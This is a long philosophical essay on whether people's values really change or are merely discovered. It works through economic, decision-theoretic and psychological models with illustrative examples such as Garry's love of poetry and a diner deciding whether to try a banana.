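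On the effortful route, something prompts a person to think about a value, and she decides that it matters more or less than she had supposed. People often hold values as truisms, without ever having considered the arguments for them. In experiments by the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson, asking people to give reasons for their values changed their ratings of those values, except when they could already defend them. Direct persuasion often fails for this reason, and because people dislike being told what to care about. Bardi and Goodwin think that for an effortful change to last, people usually need repeated reminders of what they decided, although one long, serious conversation may be enough.

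The cited experiments mostly show temporary effects, so the account of how a change becomes permanent is still largely a theory. Comparisons of Finnish students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 fit this theory. Security became more important to the students and then returned to its earlier level, so a single shock, even a large one, apparently wasn't enough to make the change last.

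In experiments on self-persuasion, people argue publicly for a position they don't hold and then, to avoid feeling inconsistent, persuade themselves that they believed it. The same seems to happen with values. Bardi and Goodwin write that these people "'realize'" that a value has a different priority for them than they had thought, and don't think they are changing. If that is right, a psychologist can give someone a new priority in an afternoon, and that person will believe she has learned something about herself.

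### Latent values and questionnaires

Suppose Ewa moves from Poland to Britain. She rates self-direction three out of seven soon after arriving and five two years later, using the scale and understanding the words exactly as before. She may have come to value independence because her new life rewarded it. Or she may have valued it for years, resenting it whenever her mother chose her clothes, but understood why only after spending time away from home. Her two scores would be the same in either case.

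The circular pattern doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a woman who discovers that she values independence will probably also lower her rating for conformity. The finding about life events doesn't either, since Marta had to move to the coast to discover how much she loved open water. Even socialisation, as psychologists measure it, could partly be people noticing values they had no reason to think about in their old surroundings.

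It would help to know more about Ewa before she left. If her sister remembers the arguments about clothes, or Ewa's diary is full of plans to live alone, Ewa was probably mistaken about herself when she gave the three. Researchers could also randomly assign people with similar values to different settings and see whether they still differed years later. This would resemble comparing the two lives of Ines, who came to love solitude or company depending on which year came first. Bardi and colleagues couldn't make this comparison, because their recruits, students and migrants had all chosen where to go.

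## The objection that fundamental values stay fixed

Suppose researchers could show that Ewa didn't value independence at all before she left Poland. Someone who believes fundamental values are fixed could still say that she changed only her means of getting something she already valued. Perhaps she has always wanted other people's respect. Her mother's friends respected obedient daughters, and her colleagues in Britain respect people who make up their own minds. This objection grants that Ewa came to value independence, and denies only that she values it for its own sake.

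### Shallow and fundamental values

Ammann illustrates the objection with two examples. In one, she likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box, so she values having the box at hand. When she finds out it is empty, she loses interest in it. In a sense her values have changed, but she likes chocolates as much as ever. In the other example, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and ends up loving it. Perhaps he wanted pleasure all along and now values poetry as a new way to get it, just as she valued the box as a way to get chocolates.

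The objection is that people's "shallow" values change while their "fundamental" ones stay the same. Ammann points out that "fundamental" might mean only "less likely to change", which her thesis already allows for. The objection works only if every shallow value is just a means to a fundamental one that never changes.

The yellow box example is convincing because a belief fully explains why she wants the box. She would have been just as happy with a blue box and would not care about an empty yellow one. Whether Garry's case is similar depends on details that Ammann leaves out. Suppose he reads poems in bed because they relax him, and gives them up when he finds that crosswords relax him more. Then he valued poetry only as a means to relaxation. But suppose he spends a Saturday looking for a book by a poet who mostly makes him sad, and is indignant when the library throws her work away. He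 would then feel a loss if he had to swap poetry for something equally pleasant, so by Kubala's test he values it for its own sake. Someone who believes that fundamental values stay fixed has to show that Garry valued poetry only as a means.

### Values we would not want to lose

A reader who commented on the last essay in Ammann's series argued that our real terminal values are the ones we don't want to change or lose, and that what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values. On this view, our preferences about how to organise society, for example, aren't terminal, because they should change over time. Our terminal values are a set of "meta-values" about how the other values should change.

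In the comment, the reader claims that terminal values don't change and that we shouldn't want them to. The reader gives up the first claim almost immediately, conceding that actual people aren't coherent enough to have immutable terminal values and that their values drift. Ammann's thesis is about actual people, so she and the reader agree that people's values change.

The remaining claim is about what we should want, and the reader builds it into the definition of a terminal value. But people can value a thing for its own sake without wanting to value it forever. A father loves building block towers with his two-year-old for its own sake, not to improve her coordination. He expects to find it dull by the time she is ten, and this doesn't bother him. His love of the game is a terminal value while it lasts. Calling it instrumental because he is content to lose it would misuse the word, which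 means valuing something as a means.

The appeal to meta-values has a similar problem. Suppose a woman wants her views about society to follow the best arguments she hears, and over thirty years she comes to care about prisoners, whom she used to ignore. Her wish to follow good arguments stays the same and governs the change. That doesn't show that she cares about prisoners as a means to following good arguments. She also wants her beliefs to follow the evidence, but her belief that Jupiter has moons isn't a means to following the evidence.

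### Stable tastes in economics

The most developed version of the objection comes from economics. Hargreaves Heap (2024) says in *What to Do about Preference Change?* that most economists have ignored changes of preference. Stigler and Becker (1977) at least defend doing so in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that tastes differ and argument can't change them. Stigler and Becker instead take it to mean that arguing over tastes is like arguing over the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. This is a stronger claim than the view that values are fixed, since a person's values could stay fixed even if nobody shared them.

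Stigler and Becker begin by separating what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses goods, time and skill to produce what they call "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, and its tastes concern only these. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing one more unit. When people start doing something more often, Stigler and Becker look for a fall in a shadow price before they consider a change in taste.

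The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker accept that he will want to hear more of it, but think that listening has made him better at enjoying music, not fonder of it. Take the mother who travels to Bayreuth, and suppose that she once found Wagner hard going. In a simplified version of their model, her weekly musical enjoyment is

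*M* = *tS*,

where *t* is the number of hours she listens and *S* is her skill. At a skill of 1, an hour gives her one unit of enjoyment. At a skill of 3 it gives her three, so the cost of a unit has fallen from an hour to twenty minutes.

How much she now listens depends on her tastes. Suppose that *M* units of musical enjoyment are worth 4√*M* to her, and that each hour of listening costs her something worth 1 that she could have done instead. She does best by choosing the *t* that maximises

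4√(*tS*) − *t*,

which is *t* = 4*S*. So at a skill of 1 she listens for four hours a week and gets 4 units of enjoyment, and at a skill of 3 she listens for twelve hours and gets 36. A friend would say that she had fallen in love with opera. But the worth of a unit of enjoyment follows the same formula as before, and in that sense her tastes haven't changed.

If *M* units were instead worth 20 − 16/*M* to her, she would listen less as her skill grew, because she would have enough sooner. Her best choice would be *t* = 4/√*S*. She would still start at four hours, but at a skill of 3 she would listen for only about two hours and twenty minutes and get 6.9 units of enjoyment. In economists' terms, her demand for musical enjoyment is elastic in the first case, where cutting the time needed per unit to a third multiplies her consumption by nine, and inelastic in the second, where the same cut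 multiplies it by only 1.7. Stigler and Becker say that enjoyment rises with skill, but that listening time need not, and is more likely to rise the more elastic the demand.

They explain heroin addiction with the same model, but with the effect of past consumption reversed. Taking heroin now makes it harder to produce euphoria later, so the price of euphoria rises. If demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, users take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. They argue that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, not what they want. They treat fashion as a source of social distinction. A garment provides that distinction only while it is new in the right way, so people stop wearing last year's coat without any change in their underlying taste.

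The model also suggests a rival explanation for the finding that people's priorities change more in their twenties than in their fifties. Stigler and Becker argue that when surroundings change permanently, young people adapt more because they have more years to benefit from new skills and fewer old skills to abandon. A migrant of twenty-two might work at building an independent life while one of sixty might not, even if both wanted the same things.

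*Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs, 2021) extends this approach to virtue, treating it as a form of human capital and so as a tool rather than a taste. Bob's compassion would then be a skill he had acquired. But being good at comforting people isn't the same as caring about them. A confidence trickster may be excellent at calming a frightened widow without caring about her, and a clumsy man who says all the wrong things may lie awake worrying about her. If the recruits used to bore Bob and he now minds when they are unhappy, a gain in skill doesn't explain the most important part of the change.

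The same doubt applies to music. A critic may hear every modulation in an opera and be bored throughout. Her *S* in the model is low, because *S* measures how much enjoyment she gets from an hour of music, not how much she hears. *S* therefore includes much of what we ordinarily call loving music. When it rises, the listener has learned something, come to care more, or both, and the model counts each as a gain in skill.

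Stigler and Becker want to establish that one may "usefully treat tastes as stable over time", and they say the choice between their view and the usual one should depend on which yields more useful results. They grant that nobody could prove their thesis directly. An assumption can be useful without being true, as when a street map treats the ground as flat. So even if economists never needed to mention a change in taste, someone who believes values are fixed would still need to argue that people's tastes really stay the same.

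### New beliefs and new wants

Decision theory has a standard way to separate the two explanations. In Leonard Savage's version, an agent chooses between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. She assigns each state a probability and each consequence a utility, which is roughly how much she wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities.

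Suppose Ammann thinks it 90 per cent likely that there are chocolates in the yellow box. Getting them has a utility of 10 for her, an empty box has a utility of 0, and the effort of fetching the box reduces her utility by 2. The expected utility of fetching it is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so she gets up. If she learns beforehand that the box is empty, her probability of finding chocolates falls to 0, the expected utility becomes 0 × 10 − 2 = −2, and she stays in her chair. She would also stay there if her probability remained 0.9 but she had gone off chocolates, so that their utility fell to 1, since 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1.

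*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three ways of modelling changes in preference. In the most restrictive, only the agent's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, her fundamental desires can change as well. The view that fundamental values stay fixed allows only the first two.

If we list the possible consequences as "an evening with poetry" and "an evening with television", Garry's utility for the first has risen. If we list them as "a pleasant evening" and "a dull evening", his utilities may be unchanged, and only his probability that poetry will be pleasant has risen. We can use either description whatever Garry is like, so the arithmetic can't determine which model fits him, and we need some other reason to choose one.

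Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, look for the reason in Garry's mind. They take preferences to be mental states that cause people's choices, not just summaries of those choices. Some preferences depend on others. For example, someone may prefer the lottery ticket in your left hand because she prefers winning and believes that ticket has won. On their account, a preference is fundamental if no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. A fundamental preference change occurs when at least one such preference changes, appears or disappears.

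New information can cause a change of this kind. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who gets a letter telling her that someone she loved has died, and who afterwards no longer cares for company. The news changed her without making parties a worse means to anything she wanted. One could object that it did make them worse, since parties are now painful and she never liked pain. That might be true in the first months, but it explains much less if, ten years later, she is no longer in pain and simply prefers to stay home.

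If no preference were fundamental, each would rest on another, and the chain would have to go on forever or come round in a circle. Strohmaier and Messerli think a finite brain couldn't hold an endless chain, and that a circle would justify nothing. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money can't then prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. In ordinary life people also reach a point where they just like one thing better. One of the book's characters prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Happy childhood reading may have caused this preference, but she doesn't prefer the smell as a means to something else.

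The existence of fundamental preferences doesn't show that they change, since a believer in fixed values relies on them too. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that they do change, based on what we know about the causes of preferences. If preferences are states of the brain, and heroin disrupts the brain, it would be surprising if heroin left every fundamental preference untouched. Growing up and pregnancy also alter the body in ways that may well affect fundamental preferences. Their other argument is about simplicity. Stigler and Becker avoid changes of taste, but they have to add euphoria, a stock of capacity for producing it, and an assumption about demand. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's complaint that such additions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

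The argument from the brain is weaker for heroin than it looks, because Stigler and Becker can agree that the drug alters the brain and say that the change is in the capacity for euphoria, which is roughly what doctors call tolerance. The argument works better for growing up. The boy who fell in love at sixteen didn't become more efficient at producing something he had wanted at eight, unless we describe what he wanted so broadly that it includes both being left alone with his model aeroplanes and being with his girlfriend.

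A preference can be both fundamental and derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy because she thinks it limits corruption, but who would prefer it even if it didn't. Garry might have come to value poems in both ways gradually. At first he read them only for pleasure. Now he still enjoys them but would care about them even if he didn't, so he has gained a final value without losing his old reason for reading. If he told us he reads for pleasure, that would be true, but we might wrongly conclude that his values hadn't changed.

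### When different properties matter

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models an agent who judges her options by some of their properties and ignores the rest. The properties that count for her, called "motivationally salient", can change over time. An underlying "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed.

In their example, an agent chooses between cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. The table shows how the agent compares two of the cakes depending on which properties are salient.

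| Salient properties | A sweet, unhealthy cake against a plain, healthy one |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Prefers the healthy cake |
| Sweetness only | Prefers the sweet cake |
| Health only | Prefers the healthy cake |
| Neither | Doesn't mind which |

An agent who used to think only about sweetness and starts to think about health will reverse her preference, even though the weighing relation stays the same. Dietrich and List mention someone who used to care whether food tasted rich but, after suffering from gallstones, cares instead whether it is healthy.

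This might seem to be the stable ranking beneath changing preferences that the fixed-value view needed. Strohmaier and Messerli come close to reading it that way. They think the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, so the changes in the model aren't fundamental. Dietrich and List allow two interpretations. In the first, the weighing relation isn't a preference, and the agent's preferences really change. In the second, she has stable preferences over options *as she perceives them*, and only her perception changes. They suggest that psychology may have to decide between the two.

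But neither interpretation makes the weighing relation a set of values in the sense that matters here. Before his illness, the man with gallstones felt nothing about whether food was healthy and never considered it when deciding what to eat. The relation ranked health above richness even then, but this meant only that he would put health first if both mattered to him. Like the pattern of responses that made Ines come to love solitude in one life and company in the other, it describes how he would come to value things. If valuing something partly means giving it weight in one's decisions, he didn't value healthy food before and does now, whether for its own sake or as a way to avoid pain.

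What is salient to someone can change without his values changing. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an addiction to alcohol who stays out of a bar because he knows that he would notice everything tempting about the wine inside and want to drink it. The temptation would be closer to a mood, and he needn't think his values would change when he entered and change back when he left. We would say he had come to value a property only if it stayed salient for some time and its effect on him seemed appropriate to him.

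There is also little reason to think the weighing relation itself never changes. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student whose relation ranks any combination of properties that includes a lot of mathematics below having no salient properties. No shift of attention could make her prefer physics, which involves a lot of mathematics, to a great professor's course that involves none. Yet people who hated mathematics at school sometimes become devoted to it. Some of them may have noticed a further property, such as elegance, and their relation may have ranked mathematics with elegance highly all along, but we have no independent reason to believe this of all of them.

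Dietrich and List also describe three problems with treating every change of preference as a response to new information. First, the person would need to have already assigned some probability to everything she later learned, so she could never come across a possibility that hadn't occurred to her. Second, she could hardly switch back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings changed, because information normally accumulates. Third, the man outside the bar would have no need to keep away from it, since someone whose wants never change can trust his later self to do what he now thinks best. Stigler and Becker avoid some of these problems, because in their model skills can fade and information is only one of the things that change. Someone who says that Garry merely *learned* that poetry was pleasant can't avoid them so easily.

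### Whether a deeper value can always be found

Ammann's main reply is that the objection is too easy to make. If she stops valuing the yellow box, we can explain this by her liking for chocolates. If she stops liking chocolates, we can appeal to her liking for tasty food, and if that fades, to her wish for pleasure. We can keep appealing to more fundamental values without limit. She concludes that the theory "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)".

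Suppose Garry gives up poetry, wine and central heating and enters a monastery. He no longer seems to be after pleasure, so someone who insists that his values never changed may say that he always wanted peace. If he leaves after six years to nurse his difficult brother, the same person may say that he always wanted to be needed. The supposedly fixed value has a different name at each stage, and we learn the name only after seeing what he does.

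Ammann adds that we learn little about actual people from such abstract ends. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help her predict whether he will get into jazz, let alone how or why. This complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a general principle can help with prediction once it is combined with particular facts. We can't use the law of conservation of energy to predict where a ball will land until we know how fast and in which direction it was thrown. Similarly, knowing that Garry seeks pleasure might help us predict a good deal once we also know about his ear for music, his friends and his spare time.

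The best answer for a believer in fixed values is therefore to name the fixed end in advance and say what would count against it, so that the theory isn't empty. Stigler and Becker do something like this. They link a good's addictiveness to how people respond to its price, and infer that a tax will barely reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good but will greatly reduce their use of a beneficially addictive one. Dietrich and List likewise show that their model has testable consequences once we add assumptions about which properties can be salient, which situations make them so, or how the agent ranks them. For instance, if no more than three properties could ever matter to someone at once, her ranking of options could have at most eight levels, since each property is either present or absent.

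But a proposed end that is specific enough to test may fail the test. If pleasure is Garry's only final value, he should give up poems that make him miserable, and he should be willing to exchange his whole library for a pill that felt just as good. Now that he hunts for sad poems on wet Saturdays, he might refuse. We could reply that he gets a special pleasure from sad poems that no pill could supply, and perhaps he does. But if this pleasure comes from attending to how truthful her poems are, and would vanish if he learned that she had copied them, it seems to depend on his caring about the poems. In that case, he can't have come to care about them just as a means to that pleasure, because he gets it only if he already cares.

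An end may also stay fixed because it is vague. Perhaps Garry has always wanted a good life and has come to think that poetry is part of one. Poetry is then a constituent of his end, in Wiggins's sense, rather than a cause of it. He is like the people who wanted entertainment and decided on a curry and a game of cards. If nothing about him at eighteen determined that a good life would include poetry, then he gained a value when he decided that it did, even though "a good life" describes what he wanted before and after.

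Ammann's remaining reply concerns how people think about their own values. Garry's friend Harriet might talk in detail about what she finds marvellous in a poem, or she might call poetry "an effective strategy to seek pleasure". The detailed account would give Garry a much better idea of what he was missing. Ammann cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in support. She argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that we cannot reason about what is good without "thick" concepts, such as *cruel* or *graceful*, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Anderson thinks that if we gave them up, we would fail to appreciate many authentic values and have less to discuss and criticise.

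She may well be right, but this doesn't show that values change. Anderson was arguing that there are many kinds of value rather than one, and a person could hold a dozen thick values, such as courage, tact and elegance, and keep them all for life. And a theory about why Harriet reads may be true even if it would be a poor thing for her to tell Garry. Similarly, evolution may explain why parents love their children, but a parent who talked to them only about gene survival would still be doing something wrong.

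Thick concepts matter to the dispute in another way. When Garry decides whether to keep a book, he considers whether the lines are honest and whether the rhythm is clumsy, not how much pleasure it will give him. If valuing something means treating facts about it as reasons, his values consist of those considerations, and most of them meant nothing to him before he started reading. Someone may still think that a hidden drive for pleasure caused these new values, but even if it did, he could now hold them for their own sake.

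### What behaviour leaves open

Behaviour alone can't settle whether Garry's ends have changed. In the example about Wagner, a rise in skill from 1 to 3 tripled the mother's listening. But 4√(*tS*) equals (4√*S*)√*t*, so we could drop skill from the model, say that *t* hours of music are worth *a*√*t* to her, and let *a* rise from 4 to about 6.9. She would still go from four hours of listening to twelve, and she would respond in the same way if her free time became more valuable. So no record of her hours could show whether her taste stayed constant while her skill grew, or whether she simply came to like music more.

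Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a set of goals and a way of pursuing them, and show that many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Garry's reading fits someone who loves poetry and pursues it sensibly. It also fits someone who hates poetry and always does the opposite of what would suit him, or someone who has no goals and picks up books by reflex. Watching him for longer, or in more situations, doesn't remove the ambiguity.

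Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't rule out the silly ones either, because some of them are about as simple as any pair that fits. To infer what a person wants, we have to add assumptions that we can't get from observing her behaviour, for instance about which of her actions are mistakes.

This result is as much a problem for someone who says Garry changed as for someone who says he didn't, because neither can settle the question with a model that matches what he does. Stigler and Becker's examples show that we can describe addicts, music lovers and followers of fashion without mentioning a change in taste, as we should have expected. Whether such a description is true of Garry depends on other things, such as what he feels when he loses a book, what he thinks about as he chooses one, and whether he would accept a substitute.

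To use this kind of evidence, we also have to assume that people who grieve at losing a thing usually cared about it, and that people's own reasons are often at least part of why they act. We make the same assumptions when we say that Ammann wanted the chocolates and not the box. Someone who believes in fixed values also needs these assumptions to say that Garry has wanted pleasure all his life. On the same assumptions, Garry's indignation at the library suggests that he has come to value poetry for its own sake.

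## Learning one's values and meeting new situations

Garry knows that he loves poetry, but people are often unsure what they value. Ammann gives the example of Fin, who can't decide what he thinks about abortion, the moral status of animals, or the value of people who don't exist yet. She argues that someone like Fin sometimes, but not always, becomes surer by changing his values.

Suppose Fin's sister asks whether he minds what happens to pigs, and he says he doesn't know. He may be unsure how much pigs feel or how much their pain matters, neither of which is a question about his own values. Or he may be unsure how much he cares. In that case, he may already care a certain amount without having noticed, or his feelings, beliefs and habits may not yet determine how much he cares. Learning about himself can be enough to make him sure only if he already cares a certain amount.

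### Learning about a fixed taste

Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, model a person who learns her own tastes by trying things, an idea they had introduced in the 1970s. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, illustrates the idea with a woman who must choose between an apple and a banana for lunch. She has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before buying it.

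In the model, how much she would get from a banana depends on an unknown quantity *θ*, which represents her true tastes. She doesn't know *θ*, so she averages over its possible values, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her. A banana is worth 8 on average if she likes bananas and 2 if she doesn't, and she thinks it 40 per cent likely that she does. For now, a banana is worth

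0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4,

so if she were buying only one lunch, she should choose the apple.

She might do better to try the banana if she will be coming back. One banana won't tell her everything, because it may be unripe. Suppose people who like bananas enjoy 90 per cent of those they eat, and people who don't like them enjoy 30 per cent. If she enjoys her first one, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that she likes bananas:

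(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 2/3.

If she enjoys the first banana, another is worth 6 to her, and she should buy it. If she doesn't, another is worth only about 2.5, and she should go back to apples, which are worth 5. There is a 54 per cent chance that she will enjoy the first, so each later lunch is worth an average of 0.54 × 6 + 0.46 × 5 = 5.54. Over three lunches, starting with a banana brings her at least 4.4 + 2 × 5.54 = 15.48, against 15 from eating apples every day. Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. The more a person explores early on, the sooner she can learn her utility function.

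These lunches are a very clear case of value discovery. Houlding states explicitly that only the diner's beliefs about her true preferences change, and that she isn't free to choose whether she truly prefers apples or bananas.

It is so clean because the model includes the assumption that there is something to discover. Houlding takes this from the completeness axiom of standard decision theory, which requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The assumption is reasonable for fruit, because the woman's tongue and her memories of other food probably largely determine whether she will like bananas. It is much less obvious that anything about Fin determines how much he cares about people who may live in five hundred years. If nothing does, he has no *θ* to learn, and a model that includes one describes him incorrectly.

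Fin also has no clear equivalent of eating the banana. He could visit a pig farm and see whether he can bear to look. If he can't, he may have discovered that he already cared about pigs, or the visit may have made him care, as may have happened to Anna at the slaughterhouse.

### When the taste itself moves

Houlding quotes a remark by the economist Herbert Simon that doesn't distinguish discovering a value from changing it. Simon writes that the consequences an organism experiences "may change the pay-off function", and explains that it doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. His explanation describes an organism learning how much it already likes cheese, whereas a change in the pay-off function would mean that eating the cheese altered how much it likes cheese.

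Houlding distinguishes the two, and describes several models of what he calls evolving utility, in which *θ* itself can change. In one, by White, the weights a person gives to different goods may change from one decision to the next, in the way that brings her the most utility, in the way that brings her the least, or at random. In another, by Meyer, outside events shift her preferences. In Witsenhausen's, the decision maker acts as though her present preferences were permanent, then reassesses them at the next decision. She doesn't have to forecast her own tastes, but she may make commitments that are hard to undo.

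These models and the discovery model can explain much of the same behaviour. Cyert and DeGroot thought learning about one's tastes could explain fads. On this account, people stop buying a product because they come to believe they never liked it as much as they had thought. Houlding thinks fads more probably come from changes in what people actually like. Stigler and Becker explained fashion by a constant wish for social distinction, so they would have rejected both accounts.

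Evidence that people learn by trying things doesn't show that they are learning about their tastes. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of the laundry detergents that 3,000 American households bought over three years. A model in which shoppers sometimes tried unfamiliar brands to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought what looked best that day. But a shopper who tries a new detergent mostly learns whether it removes wine stains and keeps colours bright, and she can learn that without learning anything about how much she likes clean shirts.

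The order of someone's experiences can help to distinguish learning about one's values from changing them. Suppose a woman dislikes her first ten olives and enjoys the next ten. If her taste for olives was fixed all along and each olive was independent evidence about it, the order shouldn't matter. With the same probabilities as for the bananas, she should then conclude that she almost certainly doesn't like olives and has a 30 per cent chance of enjoying the next one. But most of us would expect her to enjoy it, because we think she has acquired the taste.

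This doesn't prove that her taste changed. It may have been fixed, and the first ten olives may have taught her how to eat olives, which would make them a worse test of her taste than the last ten. But that explanation adds a skill to the model, and we would need to ask, as with the mother who loves Wagner, how much of the supposed skill is really liking.

### Splitting an option into finer ones

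A person may also be unsure what she wants because she hasn't looked closely enough at her options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. They can divide it or fight over it, and any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for his pastries. The option of dividing the orange includes several arrangements, and one of them gives each what they most want.

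London and Mohseni treat this as a general process that they call value refinement, and they begin with one person choosing alone. Suppose a woman is choosing between a week by the sea, which is worth 5 to her, and a week in the mountains, which is worth 6. She hasn't thought about what sort of place by the sea she would go to. If she did, she would see that it could be a fishing village, worth 8, or a resort with a disco under her window, worth 2. If she books "the seaside" without thinking further, she is equally likely to end up in either, and the average is

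0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

If she chooses now, she goes to the mountains and gets 6. If she first splits the seaside option in two, she can choose the village and get 8 instead of the seaside's average value, which hasn't risen.

In the full model, she doesn't know in advance which distinction she will draw or what the two parts will turn out to be worth. She only has probabilities for how her valuations might come out. London and Mohseni place two conditions on them. One, the refinement reflection principle, is that the present value of an option must equal the value she expects it to have after refinement:

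*U*₀(*A*) = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂].

Here *U*₀(*A*) is what the option is worth to her now, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what its two parts will be worth, *q* is the probability that she would get the first part if she chose the option without splitting it, and E is the average over everything she thinks might happen. The other condition is that she thinks the two parts might turn out to differ in value.

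Given these conditions, they prove that refining the option that currently looks best raises the value she can expect from her choice, provided that refining takes no time or effort. This is because the better of two unequal parts is always worth more than a mixture of both. The seaside example illustrates the idea but isn't a case of this result, because the seaside wasn't her best option. If it had split into parts worth 5.5 and 4.5, she would still have gone to the mountains and gained nothing. But if the mountains had been worth only 4, the seaside would have been her best option, and any difference between its two parts would have helped her. In real life thinking takes time, so she should go on refining only while she expects the gain to outweigh the time spent. If each further distinction is worth less to her than the one before, she will reach a point where she should stop and book.

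The gain is the same, and the formula above holds, whether or not her values have changed. Perhaps she has always liked quiet harbours and hated discos, and hadn't noticed that "the seaside" covered both. The arborist presumably knew that she wanted to grow trees. London and Mohseni distinguish their subject from changes of preference, describing it as "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". Yet when they compare their approach with an earlier one, they write that inquiry can "alter values themselves". Ammann counts refinement as value change. As with Clara's idea of honesty, whether refinement changes a person's values depends on whether their earlier commitments left more than one answer open.

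Refinement can also end someone's difficulty without settling what he values. Fin's uncle cooks a ham every Christmas and is hurt if anyone refuses it, and Fin doesn't know how to weigh his uncle's feelings against the pig. If he splits "going to dinner" into more specific options, he may find one that is best for both, such as offering to cook the meal himself because his uncle's back hurts. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of producing such an option, as long as the person's own expectations allow for one. If Fin finds one, he can act with a clear conscience, even though he still doesn't know how he would weigh the two and there may still be no answer.

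### Whether expectations can reveal a discovery

The refinement reflection principle suggests a way to tell discovery from change. If the woman expected to find on reflection that the seaside was worth 7 to her, she should already have raised her estimate above 5. So when a person is only finding out what she values, she shouldn't be able to predict which way her estimate will move. The woman with the banana meets this condition. A banana is worth 4.4 to her before she tries one, which equals the average of 6 and about 2.5, weighted by how likely she is to enjoy it.

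A change that she can see coming fails the condition. Suppose a boy of sixteen loves very loud music, but he has watched his older brothers lose interest in it and expects the same to happen to him. A concert is worth 7 to him today, and he expects one to be worth 3 to him when he is forty. If he thought he was only going to discover how much he liked loud music, he should already value the concert at 3. But he expects to change, and until then he likes loud music as much as he thinks he does, so he isn't making a mistake by valuing the concert at 7.

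Failing the condition doesn't prove that an agent's values changed, because people don't always use what they know. A woman may know that she enjoys parties less than she expects to and still look forward to the next one as much as ever, so her disappointment will be a discovery even though it is predictable.

We learn even less when a change passes the condition. Suppose coffee is worth 5 to a person now, and a pill is equally likely to make it worth 8 or 2 to her. The average is still 5, so she can't predict which way her valuation will move. But the pill changes her taste, and she learns nothing from it about the taste she had.

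The numbers are the same as in the seaside example, but here they describe a change in her tastes rather than a discovery about them. Suppose that by her present tastes tea is worth 6 and coffee 5. The pill is equally likely to raise her liking for coffee, in which case she will drink coffee, or to lower it, in which case she will drink tea. By her present tastes, the average value of taking the pill is 5.5, so she would do better to leave it alone and have tea. The average is 7 only if coffee is counted as worth 8, which is its value to the person she might become. The woman choosing a holiday faces no such conflict, because if she discovers that she has wanted a fishing village all along, choosing it is better both by the values she had before she thought about it and by the ones she has afterwards.

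Before we can say that refinement benefits someone by her own standards, we have to know that her later valuations are better estimates of what she already valued. The refinement reflection principle doesn't establish that they are. A predictable shift in a sensible person's valuations is fairly good evidence of change, but an unpredictable shift could be either change or discovery.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

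The woman with the banana knows that bananas exist, so she can consider in advance whether she will like them and divide her confidence between the two possibilities. People also come across possibilities that had never occurred to them, which philosophers call awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count something as outside a person's awareness if she couldn't take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, an option she would think of after ten minutes may be outside her awareness, as may an invention that nobody has thought of yet.

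Awareness growth takes people by surprise, but Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn when to expect it. A man who moves to Japan can't list what will surprise him there, since he would then already be aware of it, but he can be confident that something will. London and Mohseni attribute to Steele and Stefánsson the principle that a rational agent shouldn't expect her preference ranking to change when her awareness grows. Like the refinement reflection principle, this limits what she can foresee, and her ranking may still change.

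Dietrich and List objected that the usual account of learning has trouble with awareness growth. According to an abstract for a Stockholm University seminar, traditional Bayesianism, which revises beliefs by Bayes' theorem, gives little help with possibilities one has never considered. One proposed remedy keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Suppose Fin thinks his sister will serve lentils with probability 0.6 and fish with probability 0.4. He then hears for the first time of meat grown from cells in a tank, and gives it a probability of 0.1. Under this rule, the probability of lentils falls to 0.54 and that of fish to 0.36, so their ratio stays at three to two.

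The seminar abstract argues that the rule doesn't hold in general, and Fin's case shows how it might fail. Hearing about the new meat might remind him that his sister objects to killing animals, not to the taste of meat, and he would then think fish less likely than before. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* takes the more conservative view that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth. On her account, people whose awareness grows become able to make finer distinctions. Fin's category "something else for dinner" already included the new meat, and he can now distinguish it from the other options in that category.

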